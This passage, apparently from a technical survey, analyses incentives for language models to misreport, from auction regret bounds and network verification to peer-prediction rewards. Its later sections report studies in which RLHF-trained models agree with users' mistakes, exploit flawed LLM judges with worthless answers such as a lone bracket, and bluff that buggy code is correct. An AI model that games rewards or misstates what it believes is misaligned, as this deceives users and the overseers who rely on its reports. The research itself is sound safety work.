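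The grid fails here because the reward jumps four times within a short interval. Balcan and colleagues call rewards *dispersed* when their jumps don't cluster like this. Suppose that at most k of the N samples have a jump within a distance w of any point, and that away from the jumps the reward changes no faster than the bid or the value. Moving a bid or a value to the nearest grid point then changes the average reward by at most w + 2k/N, because no jump exceeds 2. A gain is the difference between two rewards, each depending on a value and a bid, so the grid misses at most four times this amount, or 4w + 8k/N. With 10,000 samples, w = 0.001 and k = 50, it misses at most 0.044.

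Rewards are dispersed with high probability if the bidders' values are not too concentrated. For a single item, the resulting error limit grows in proportion to the number of bidders. For bundles of goods, the limit contains the factor (n + 1)^(2ℓ), where n is the number of bidders and ℓ is the number of items. With two bidders and ten items, this factor is about 3.5 billion.

### A list of rewriting rules

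A reward model has no rival bidders to sample, so an analyst could sample prompts instead. The misreports would then be rules for answering any prompt, such as "give the true answer but remove every expression of doubt". A list of 1,024 rules has a pseudo-dimension of at most 10, because producing every pattern on 11 samples takes 2,048 functions. The analyst doesn't need a cover because the list is finite.

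For a finite list of rules, a simpler bound is also tighter. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, gives an error of at most 0.09 across all 1,024 rules with 10,000 prompts, and 0.009 with a million. This bound grows with the range of the scores, so if they lie between −20 and 20, the limits become 1.8 and 0.18 points. Because the bound holds for every rule simultaneously, it also covers a comparison between the best truthful rule and the best untruthful one.

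This certificate would be much weaker than a limit on the maximum gain. It bounds only the ex-ante gain, which is an average over prompts, so the gain on a rare prompt could still be large. It also covers only the listed rules. Extending it to all texts would require a cover, a manageable set of texts such that every other text scores about the same as one of them on the sampled prompts. Nobody knows how to build one for a reward model, whose score can change sharply with a single phrase.

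### Testing an auction from outside

Balcan and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the auction's rules. Advertisers often don't, because an online advertisement may pass through auctions run by several companies, each of which keeps its code secret. Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka (2019), in *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions*, estimate the gain from misreporting by placing real bids and recording what each one wins and costs.

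At each step of the Regret-UCB algorithm, the tester enters n auctions and divides them at random into m + 1 equal blocks. She bids her true value in one block, tries a different bid in each of the others, and compares the average rewards. Since every test uses auctions and money, she should run few tests on bids that are clearly poor.

To choose the next bids, the algorithm gives each possible bid an optimistic estimate, equal to its average reward so far plus an allowance for uncertainty. If rewards lie between −U and U and the tester has already tried a bid in c steps, the allowance at step t is

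2U√(2(m + 1) ln t/(cn)).

Suppose one bid has earned 2.0 on average with an allowance of 0.1, and another has earned 1.8 with an allowance of 0.5. Their optimistic estimates are 2.1 and 2.3, so the algorithm tests the second bid. If that bid is worse, more tests will shrink its allowance until the algorithm drops it.

Feng and colleagues define the error as the true maximum gain minus the expected average of the gains measured over T steps. For a known value and a finite set of |B| bids, the error shrinks at the rate

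(|B|/T) × (ln T/n + √(ln T/n)).

Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly halves the error. To find the worst case over all possible values, the tester has to compare pairs of values and bids. A larger term then replaces |B| inside the brackets, and the rate becomes (|B|/T) × (|B| ln T/n + √(|B| ln T/n)).

The number of auctions required can still be large. Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1, that the best of 100 bids beats each of the others by 0.1, and that the tester enters 1,000 auctions per step and tries one bid at a time. The theorem then limits the error to about 0.47 after 1,000 steps and 0.06 after 10,000 steps, which take 10 million auctions. In practice she could not calculate this limit, because it depends on how much worse the other bids are, which she doesn't know in advance.

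The theorem limits how far the measured gain can fall below the true gain, on average over many runs of the test, but it doesn't prevent the measured gain from being too high. At each step the algorithm records the highest of several noisy block averages, which tends to exceed the true maximum because choosing the highest favors averages with upward errors.

In simulated search-advertising auctions with 20 rivals and 1,000 possible bids, trying seven bids at a time worked best when the tester knew her value, and three when she did not. Trying more bids at once left fewer auctions to test each one, so the results were noisier.

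This method would suit rewards that are noisy and expensive, such as human ratings. An ordinary reward model doesn't need it, because it gives each text a fixed score with little compute. With human raters, a developer could send them some truthful answers and some answers altered by one of 100 rules, then let the algorithm decide which rules should get more ratings. The ratings must come from the same distribution throughout, and they won't if raters learn to recognize one of the alterations or the developer changes the raters' instructions halfway through.

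Feng and colleagues extend their result to a continuous range of bids by assuming that neighbouring bids lead to similar outcomes. Nobody has a comparable assumption for text that would extend the result from 100 tested rules to all the others.

### Solving a small network exactly

If an auction is a small neural network, a program can find the best misreport and prove that no other is better. Curry, Goldstein and colleagues first did this in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020). They modified RegretNet, the neural auction by Dütting and colleagues, so that they could write the whole network as a set of equations and inequalities. A solver then maximized a bidder's reward over every possible bid.

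Most units in such a network compute a weighted sum z of their inputs and output z if it is positive or 0 otherwise. Suppose the analyst knows that z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The output y then satisfies four inequalities, in which the switch s must be either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ us,  y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

When s is 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y to equal z. When s is 0, the first and third force y to equal 0. A problem with linear inequalities and whole-number switches is called a mixed-integer linear program, and commercial solvers can find its exact maximum. They fix some switches, calculate the highest reward still possible, and abandon those settings if that reward cannot beat the best bid found so far. A network with 256 such units has 2²⁵⁶ combinations of switches, and this method avoids checking every one.

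Two parts of RegretNet didn't fit this form. The formula that turns the network's output into probabilities of winning uses exponentials, so Curry and colleagues replaced it with a piecewise linear one. RegretNet also calculates payments by multiplying a bidder's bids by a fraction that itself depends on those bids. For this, they either used a slower solver that can handle such products, or let the network set payments directly and penalized it during training for charging bidders more than their bids.

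They also trained some networks so that more units stayed on one side of zero for all bids. Such a unit needs no switch, which makes the problem faster to solve.

| Bidders and items | Payment rule | Trained for stable units | Average gain found by search | Average certified gain | Share found by search | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Built in | No | 0.014 | 0.019 | 73% | 25.6 s |
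| 1 and 2 | Built in | Yes | 0.003 | 0.004 | 70% | 7.2 s |
| 1 and 2 | Penalty | Yes | 0.009 | 0.011 | 84% | 0.03 s |
| 2 and 2 | Built in | No | 0.009 | 0.014 | 64% | 13.9 s |
| 2 and 2 | Built in | Yes | 0.008 | 0.013 | 63% | 5.8 s |
| 2 and 2 | Penalty | Yes | 0.006 | 0.011 | 53% | 5.5 s |

Curry and colleagues say in summary that gradient search finds about 60–80% of the true gain, though the individual figures range from 53% to 84%. For two bidders, the figures are for the first bidder. They measured the two averages on different random sets of values, 3,000 for the search and 1,000 for the solver, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

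Each certificate covers one bidder and one set of values. The averages therefore estimate the expected ex-post gain, and a set of values outside the sample could allow a larger gain. Most certified gains were small, but a few reached about 0.1. The sampling theorem by Dütting and colleagues assumes that the best misreport in each sampled case is known, and exact solutions supply it. Together, the two results could give a proven upper bound on the average gain.

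Solving times rose quickly with the number of items, because each extra item adds another bid that the bidder can misreport. With two bidders and three items, each case took 161 seconds on average, so 1,000 cases would take about 45 hours. Extra bidders add less time because their bids stay fixed, and a case with three bidders and two items took only 5 seconds.

*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) reports complete success in verifying smaller RegretNet auctions for a single item as strategyproof, with a regret tolerance of 0.0001. Each network had two hidden layers of 50 units. For larger auctions, *Statistically Truthful Auctions via Acceptance Rule* (2024) argues that exact certification restricts a network's design and size too much. It proposes a statistical method that bounds the maximum regret with high probability and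 works with almost any auction model.

A proof about revenue can also show that a bidder could gain by lying, but not how much. For one bidder and two items, the best exactly truthful auction earns 0.55. Curry and colleagues' networks earned between 0.57 and 0.59, so the bidder could gain by lying. With two bidders and two items, nobody knows the best truthful auction, but *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (2026) proves that no truthful auction can earn more than 0.892. RegretNet earns about 0.908, so it cannot be exactly truthful.

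### How far verification has come

Curry and colleagues borrowed their method from research on verifying neural networks, which has since moved to faster techniques. However, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that verifying networks built from the units described above is NP-complete, so the time needed for an exact answer can grow exponentially in the worst case. Most current tools therefore start with an approximate upper bound and tighten it only where necessary.

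The simplest approximation passes a range of values through the network layer by layer. Suppose two inputs lie between −1 and 1, one unit adds them, another subtracts the second from the first, and the next layer adds the two results. The total is twice the first input, so it lies between −2 and 2. But each intermediate result also lies between −2 and 2, so a method that tracks only ranges puts the total between −4 and 4. This range is valid but twice as wide as it should be, and the excess grows with each layer. Better methods track how each result depends on the original inputs, which gives the exact range in this example. If the range is still too wide, the program divides the inputs into smaller regions and calculates a range for each.

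The annual competition for neural network verification tools shows what they can achieve. The largest network in the 2026 contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Teams had to prove that small changes to an image, in anywhere from one pixel to all of them, could not change its classification. Another set of problems used image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

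Reward models are transformers, which are harder to verify. The contest's benchmark for transformers used two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers cut them to two or three layers and replaced a standard component to make verification feasible. A reward model with 8 billion parameters is about 100,000 times larger.

Only one benchmark involved language. A separate language model turned each sentence into 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters used them to sort the sentences into two classes. For each original sentence, the designers generated rewordings and drew the smallest box that contained the rewordings' numbers. The teams had to prove that the classifier gave every point in the box the same label. The proof covers neither rewordings that fall outside the box nor the language model that produced the numbers.

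Memory is another obstacle, because standard tools keep the network's weights and many intermediate coefficients on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the weights between two GPUs, which reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks and left the bounds unchanged. Dividing the coefficients as well halved the memory but loosened the bounds. In a six-layer network, the bounds were still valid but differed from the single-GPU result by more than 700, which made them useless.

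Certificates also depend on the software being correct. The contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and one benchmark contains hidden violations that ordinary searches rarely find, to catch tools that falsely claim a proof. When a result is very close to the limit, rounding may also put it on different sides on two computers. In Curry and colleagues' auctions, the solver's figures differed from the network's by about a millionth, which hardly matters for a gain of 0.01.

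### What a proof about a reward model would have to cover

Even if a verifier could handle a full-sized reward model, the analyst would still have to define the false answers mathematically, and no set of inequalities separates false texts from true ones. The analyst could instead use a template whose every completion is false, such as a claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. With 10 gaps and 20 choices of wording for each, the template gives about 10 trillion answers, too many to score individually. The verifier could calculate an upper limit on the score over a region of the network's input space that contains all of them. This limit would be valid, but it might be higher than the highest score among the answers, because the region would also contain points that match no text.

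The truthful side is easier to bound, because any true answer the analyst finds gives a lower limit on the best true answer's score. If the verifier proves that no false answer from the template scores above 4.2, and the analyst has a true answer that scores 3.9, the gain is at most 0.3. Finding a higher-scoring true answer would only lower this figure. An incomplete search for true answers therefore never invalidates an upper bound, although it can make a measured gain too large to serve as a lower bound.

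Such a certificate would apply to one question and one template. A false answer written in some other way might score higher.

### A reward with a limit built in

A designer can choose a reward that makes a limit easier to prove, rather than proving one for an existing reward. Qiu, Carroll and Allen do this in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* with *peer prediction*, which rewards a language model when its answer helps to predict other models' answers. This method needs no record of the right answers.

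Several models, the participants, answer the same question separately. Another model, the expert, then considers one participant's answer, called the target. It calculates how probable this answer is, first without any help and then after reading the answer of a different participant, the source. The source's score is

ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the probability from 20% to 50%, the source earns ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability from 20% to 10%, the source loses about 0.69. The algorithm repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert. The experts can also be rewarded based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the target's actual answer. This is a proper scoring rule, so an expert does best by stating its real probabilities.

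A small example shows why honesty pays. Suppose two participants answer a yes-or-no question, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and their beliefs agree 80% of the time. The expert knows this. The source then earns ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 when the answers match and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 when they differ. If the other participant is honest, the source's average score depends on its strategy as follows:

| Source's strategy | Average score |
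|---|---|
| Say what it believes | 0.19 |
| Always say "yes" | −0.22 |
| Say the opposite of what it believes | −0.64 |

The paper's first theorem generalizes this result. It assumes that all participants and experts have the same *prior*, meaning they agree beforehand on how likely each combination of answers is. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. A participant's maximum gain in expected score from lying is therefore zero if the others are honest.

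However, another equilibrium can give the same score. If the other participant in the example always says the opposite of what it believes, the source earns 0.19 by doing the same and −0.64 by being honest, so it gains 0.83 from lying. In a second-price auction, by contrast, truthful bidding is best whatever the other bidders do.

### How many models the theorem needs

Models trained on different data will not share a prior, so a second theorem allows their priors to differ. It assumes that each prior is an independent draw from the same distribution, and that the algorithm averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. With probability at least 1 − δ, honest reporting is then an ε-equilibrium, in which nobody gains more than ε by being the only one to lie. The number of participants and the number of experts must each be at least

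(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ),

where |A| is the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how much one participant's answer can change the probability of another's, and L₀ limits how much two priors can disagree about an answer. Both are logarithms of ratios. For a question with four options, suppose that everyone always gives each option a probability of between 1% and 97%. Each limit is then at most ln 97, or about 4.6, so their sum is a little over 9.

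With a sum of 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires these numbers of models:

| Setting | Participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem, four possible answers | About 8,300 | About 8,300 |
| Theorem, any text of up to 1,024 characters | About 8 million | About 8 million |
| Training experiment in the paper | 4 | 1 |

Free text needs so many because the formula includes the logarithm of the number of possible answers, and that logarithm is about 5,000 for texts of this length. Even 8 million is probably too few, because a sum of 10 means that reading one answer can make another at most about 22,000 times as likely, and the ratio could easily be higher for a near-copy of a long text. A version of the condition that also appears in the proof divides by ε² instead of ε, which would make the required numbers roughly ten times larger at ε = 0.1.

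These numbers are sufficient, not necessary, so peer prediction might work with far fewer models. However, the theorem does not prove a limit on the gain in the experiments.

### Results with four participants

To test the method in training, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then collected free-text answers from four copies of the model, one of which was told to deceive, and scored them with peer prediction, using SmolLM, a model with only 135 million parameters, as the expert. Training on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers restored most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than training on a judge's quality ratings, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

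In separate tests, weaker experts were often better at distinguishing honest participants from deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies on the source, so a misleading answer hurts its predictions more than those of a strong expert, which can work out the answer itself and learns little from the source. They found the same pattern with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to.

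The scores were much less reliable on individual questions. An honest copy of a model scored higher than a deceptive copy of the same model on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models involved. Average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 across mathematical topics, but the correlation was close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A reward that encourages a model to say what it believes can still reward a mistake that other models share.

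The assumption that the others are honest mattered in practice too. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers earned less than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but more when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, a participant still did better on average by being honest, even when the other three were mostly deceptive. Qiu and colleagues have no theorem that explains this difference, and their guarantees don't cover participants that lie together. Copies of one language model may be especially likely to do this, because training on the same reward changes them all in the same way.

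## Whether the measured gain predicts what training produces

A misreport can earn more reward than the truth and still never appear in a trained model's answers, because training reinforces only responses that the model writes. The result of training therefore depends on the starting model as well as the reward. Two studies from 2026, one on agreeing with users' mistakes and one on bluffing about bugs in programs, test most directly whether the measured gain predicts what training produces.

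### From a reward gap to a change in behaviour

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia consider prompts in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. The *optimisation strength* β is 1/τ, the inverse of the weight on the drift penalty, so a strength of 2 means τ = 0.5. Their first theorem covers the exact solution of the training problem:

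change in the agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)].

The covariance and the average are both over the base policy's responses to the prompt. Suppose a fraction p of these responses agree with the user, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(βr) over agreeing and correcting responses. The agreement rate after training is then

p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀),

so agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately

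β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting).

Under weak optimisation, the sign of the average reward gap therefore determines the direction of the change. The size of the change also depends on p(1 − p), which is largest when the base policy agrees half the time and close to zero when it almost always or almost never agrees.

For example, suppose every agreeing response scores 0.5 points above every correction, and the optimisation strength is 2. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7:

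| Agreement before training | Agreement after training |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 73% |

The gain from misreporting is 0.5 in every row, but agreement rises by 20 percentage points or more in the last two rows and hardly at all in the first. To raise agreement from 0.1% to 40% at the same strength, the gain would have to be about 3.3 points.

For best-of-N selection, the change in agreement A is N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where U is the fraction of the base policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. Only the order of the scores matters, so a misreport that beats the truthful report by 0.01 points has the same effect as one that beats it by 10. If every agreeing response outscores every correction, the system returns an agreeing response whenever the N samples contain one. With N = 4, this happens 59% of the time if the base policy agrees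 with 20% of users, but only 0.4% of the time if it agrees with 0.1%. At 0.1%, drawing 1,000 samples raises agreement only to 63%.

### Reward gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from a sycophancy test in which the user makes a mistake. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

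The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers then checked whether the sign of the gap predicts behaviour. They had a different language model answer the prompts and used best-of-N selection to choose among its answers. Agreement rose with N on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative one. Selecting by a reward necessarily favours whatever that reward scores highly, but here gaps measured on one model's instructed answers also predicted the direction of change in another model's ordinary answers.

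They also compared two public versions of a language model and found that the one trained with reinforcement learning agreed with users' mistakes more often. This is weaker evidence about the gaps, because they did not train that version against the reward models they had measured.

These gaps compare average answers rather than the best ones, so they are not gains from misreporting. The instruction to agree may also have produced a more encouraging style, and the study did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts have no truth to misreport, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

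In theory, the gap comes from annotators' preferences. If these fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the average gap equals the average log-odds with which annotators prefer an agreeing response to a correction. The average gap can be negative even when annotators usually prefer agreement. Suppose annotators prefer nine-tenths of agreeing responses to corrections 60% of the time, and the other tenth only 1% of the time. They then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average gap is about −0.09.

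Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative.

In the example with a constant gap of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 and returns agreement to the base policy's rate, so a model that agreed with 20% of mistakes before training would still agree with 20% afterwards. They prove that no other policy meeting this condition is closer to the one ordinary training would produce, but they did not train a model with the penalty. The penalty also requires a program that reliably detects agreement, and a model could learn to exploit that program's errors. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, in which a penalty of this kind reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

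### Forecasts of training runs

The covariance between a response feature and a change in reward predicts the effect of real training fairly well, at least for formatting and length. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered a reward model in eight ways, for example by increasing the reward for headers or reducing it for lists. Before training, they sampled responses from the current language model and calculated this covariance for each feature. They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models from six starting points, in 54 runs.

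Two of the alterations made responses so long that many hit the length limit, so the researchers excluded them under a rule fixed in advance. For the other six, the covariance predicted the direction of all 20 changes on which the forecasts for the six starting points agreed. It also explained 82% of the variation in headers, lists and length after 200 steps.

A rival forecast used the drop in score when a program deletes a feature and leaves the rest of the response unchanged. It explained only 50%, mainly because it missed changes in length. Deleting a hedge from an answer is the same kind of test. It measures how the hedge itself affects the reward, but training also changes other features that tend to occur in high-scoring responses.

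After 200 steps, the changes were only about a fifth to a quarter of the size that the exact solution gives from the covariance and the drift penalty. In longer runs, reducing τ to a quarter of its value should have quadrupled the final change but only about doubled it. A real model in the earlier example might therefore end well below 40% agreement.

Wang and colleagues also forecast how each alteration would affect the difference between the original reward model's scores and those of two stronger reward models, which measures how far a model is exploiting errors in the reward. The forecast ranked the six alterations almost perfectly over steps 20 to 30, but the order had largely reversed by step 200. When they instead replaced the reward model with a better one, the forecast order held for the whole run. A measurement on the starting model can therefore stop predicting the order partway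 through a run.

### Flaws that the model has to find

The covariance combines how often a model writes a kind of response with how well the reward scores it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested these two factors separately. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. These judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening bracket or a bare assertion that the answer is correct. Before training, the model wrote such answers in only 19 of about 175,000 responses. In three runs against the most vulnerable judge, it did not learn to exploit these flaws within 300 steps.

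The researchers then added 14 worthless patterns to the model's fine-tuning data at different rates and ran 33 more training runs. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of them. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest product of frequency and acceptance rate. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of these runs, and the pattern the model wrote most often in only 2.

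Later in training, the acceptance rate mattered more. In four further runs, the model began with two patterns and wrote one about four to six times as often as the other, but the judge accepted the rarer one more often. The common pattern became established first in all four runs. In three of them, the rarer pattern later replaced it. In the fourth, the rarer pattern had already disappeared from the model's responses, so training could not reinforce it.

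The model exploited the judges only on hard problems. Early in training, vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of its responses to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of its responses to easy ones. One judge accepted the lone bracket 63% of the time, so the bracket earned about 0.4 more than an ordinary attempt on a hard problem, but nothing extra on an easy one. A right answer would usually have earned more than the bracket on both, but the model seldom found one on hard problems. In training, the bracket's advantage therefore depended on the honest answers the model could actually write. When Lyu and colleagues adjusted their score to compare patterns with those answers, it predicted more accurately which patterns the model would exploit.

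Like a lone bracket, which isn't a misreport, a false answer must appear in the model's responses before training can reinforce it. But its frequency before training is, on its own, a poor guide to how soon it will become common. *SimHack* (2026) describes models that exploited a reward more often than others before training but took much longer to do so in most of their responses. The timing also varied widely across training procedures applied to the same starting model.

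### When a bluff pays more than an honest attempt

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study a reward simple enough for the gain to be calculated. A model reads a Python function and labels it "correct" or "buggy". If it chooses "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and it earns r if a program confirms the failure. A "correct" label earns b without any check. They omitted this check to represent bugs that a developer's tests would miss.

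Suppose the model has detected that the function has a bug. It can bluff by answering "correct", for a reward of b, or make an honest attempt, which succeeds with probability p and has an average reward of pr. The gain from bluffing is b − pr, which is positive when pr/b is below 1. For one of the code models, b was 0.3 and p was 0.735. With r = 0.388, pr/b was 0.95 and bluffing gained about 0.015. Raising r to 0.817 brought pr/b to 2, and bluffing then lost 0.30.

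They also used logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The model could earn b without a valid proof by claiming that the statement follows. To earn r for saying that it doesn't, the model had to list everything that does follow. In a third task, on school mathematics, the unchecked report was "I don't know", so bluffing meant claiming ignorance. They trained models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They called a run collapsed if at most 20% of the relevant verdicts were honest at the end, and surviving if at least 60% were.

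| Task and starting model | p before training | Nearest ratio at which every run collapsed | Nearest ratio at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.77 | None collapsed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder (3B) | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
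| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The sign of the gain predicts much of this without a fitted constant. Every run with a ratio of 0.80 or less collapsed, and no run with a ratio above 1 did. Most of the limits in the table come from only one or two runs, and the limits for code are far apart.

The collapsed models seem to have been misreporting rather than confused. Before training the model on the two-step puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to its internal activations to detect whether a statement follows. After the collapse, the classifier's scores still clearly distinguished puzzles where the statement follows from those where it doesn't, although the model now said nearly every statement follows.

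### Why the starting gain sometimes misleads

On the two-step puzzles, two rewards with the same starting gain produced opposite results. One used a program to check each honest attempt. The other was a lottery that gave r for an honest verdict with probability 0.77, the model's initial success rate, whether or not the supporting list was valid. With b = 0.6 and r = 0.737, bluffing initially gained about 0.03 under both. All four runs with the lottery ended with at most 1% honest verdicts. The four runs with the checker fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85%.

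The checker rewarded only valid attempts, so the model got better at them. Its success rate rose to about 0.87, which turned the gain from bluffing into a loss of about 0.04. This happened only if the success rate rose before bluffs had replaced the attempts. At a ratio of 0.93, the model kept making attempts in one of two runs with the checker, and at 0.80 it did so in none.

Training the model before introducing the difficult reward also increased honesty. On the three-step puzzles, three runs at r/b = 1.39 ended between 20% and 47% honest. Three other runs with the same payoffs started from a model already trained under a reward for valid proofs and lists only, and they ended between 78% and 82% honest.

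Honesty could also fall when bluffing earned less than an honest attempt. At a ratio of 1.25, Qwen2.5-Coder identified 66% of buggy programs before training, none after 30 steps and 39% after 100. "Correct" is the right verdict for correct programs, which made up half the training data, and learning to say it there made the model say it about buggy programs too. Bottman and Oblomkov derive an approximate condition for a training step to increase honesty:

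p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (Wₒ × c)/(Wₜ × b).

In this formula, p̃ is the success rate, weighted towards programs on which the model's verdict is still uncertain. Wₜ and Wₒ measure how uncertain its verdicts are on buggy and correct programs, respectively, and c is what the model loses by calling a correct program buggy. The coupling s compares the effect of an update on correct programs with that of an update on other buggy programs, both measured on the verdict for a buggy program. For Qwen2.5-Coder, κ was about 0.9 before training, so honesty should rise from the first step only if the ordinary ratio pr/b is above about 2.1. As the model's verdicts on correct programs become more certain, κ shrinks and honesty can recover.

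When the researchers removed the correct programs from the training data, the dip disappeared. The model identified 92% of bugs after 10 steps and all of them after 20, but by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy.

A larger reward for the honest verdict also led the models to call correct programs incorrect. At a reward ratio of 3, the share of correct programs that Qwen2.5-Coder called correct fell from 80% to 13% within 30 steps and was 45% after 100. Phi-3.5-mini's share fell from 74% to 30% and ended at 52%. At a ratio of 2, Qwen2.5-Coder ended at 79% and Phi-3.5-mini at 78%, both close to where they had started.

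The gain b − pr misses these problems partly because it assumes that the model knows there is a bug. Suppose instead that the model gives a bug a probability of q. Saying "correct" still earns b, while saying "buggy" earns q × pr on average, so "buggy" pays more only if q exceeds b/(pr). If a truthful report is the verdict that the model thinks more likely, the gains with b = 0.3 are as follows:

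| Ratio pr/b | "Buggy" pays more if the model is | Maximum gain from misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | More than 80% sure of a bug | 0.11, for a model just over 50% sure |
| 2 | More than 50% sure | 0 |
| 3 | More than 33% sure | 0.15, for a model just under 50% sure |

The maximum gain over all beliefs is thus positive at the ratio where honesty temporarily collapsed and at the ratio that produced false accusations. It is zero at a ratio of 2, where the verdicts stayed balanced. This match between the gain and the training results could be partly luck, since each code model was trained only once at each ratio. But it illustrates why the definition covers every belief, including uncertain ones.

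The training algorithm matters too. These runs used group relative policy optimization without dividing by the spread of the scores. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing by the spread would lower the threshold ratio for the two-step puzzles from about 1 to 0.77, but they did not test this. The gain from bluffing would be the same with or without the division.

### Average, maximum and reachable gain

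A rare misreport with a very high score can have almost no effect under weak optimisation and take over under strong optimisation. Suppose every correction scores 1 point, while 99% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 1% score 5. The average gap is −0.95, which favours correction, but the maximum gain from misreporting is 4. If the base policy agrees 20% of the time, the exact solution gives these results:

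| Optimisation strength β | (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀) | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | −0.95 | 20% |
| 0.5 | −0.79 | 14% |
| 1 | −0.09 | 19% |
| 2 | 1.70 | 88% |
| 5 | 3.08 | Almost 100% |

The middle column is Shapira and colleagues' penalty formula without the rule that replaces negative values with zero. It can be read as an effective gain, which equals the average gap under weak optimisation and approaches the maximum gain of 4 as optimisation gets stronger. Best-of-N selection follows a similar pattern. Agreement falls to about 1% with 4 samples, then rises to 12% with 64 and 86% with 1,000. A study that sampled 64 agreeing answers would have about an even chance of missing all the high-scoring ones.

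In the paper's own example, the roles are reversed and corrections get the rare high scores. With the same numbers, the best correction outscores every agreeing response by 4 points, so no misreport is profitable. Agreement still rises from 20% to 27% at a strength of 0.5, because most corrections score below the agreeing responses. At a strength of 2, it falls below 1%. Training can therefore increase misreports even when the maximum gain is zero, if the model rarely writes the truthful answers that score best.

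The *reachable gain* counts only misreports and truthful answers that the model writes often enough for training to find. The exact solution suggests how often that is. If all truthful answers have the same score and the base policy writes a misreport with probability q, the misreport must score about τ × ln(1/q) points higher to become as likely as the truth. The table gives exact values:

| How often the base policy writes the misreport | Gain needed, τ = 2 | Gain needed, τ = 0.5 | Gain needed, τ = 0.1 |
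|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13.8 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 1 in a million | 27.6 | 6.9 | 1.4 |

A misreport that gains 4 points and occurs once in 1,000 responses stays in the minority when τ is 2 but becomes the usual answer when τ is 0.5.

Actual training is also limited by the number of responses it samples, which was 76,800 in each run by Lyu and colleagues. A misreport with a probability of one in a million would have about a 7% chance of appearing in such a run, however large its gain. It becomes more likely to appear if training first reinforces similar responses, so training may later find a misreport that the starting model would almost never produce.

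For a short run or a strong drift penalty, the average gap weighted by p(1 − p) is the best of these predictors. In a longer run with a weak penalty, the largest gain among misreports that the model sometimes writes becomes more informative. The developer should measure it again at checkpoints, because what the model tends to write and its success rates both change. The maximum over all texts is most useful when nobody knows how strong the optimisation will be or which model it will start from, as when a developer publishes a reward model for others to use.
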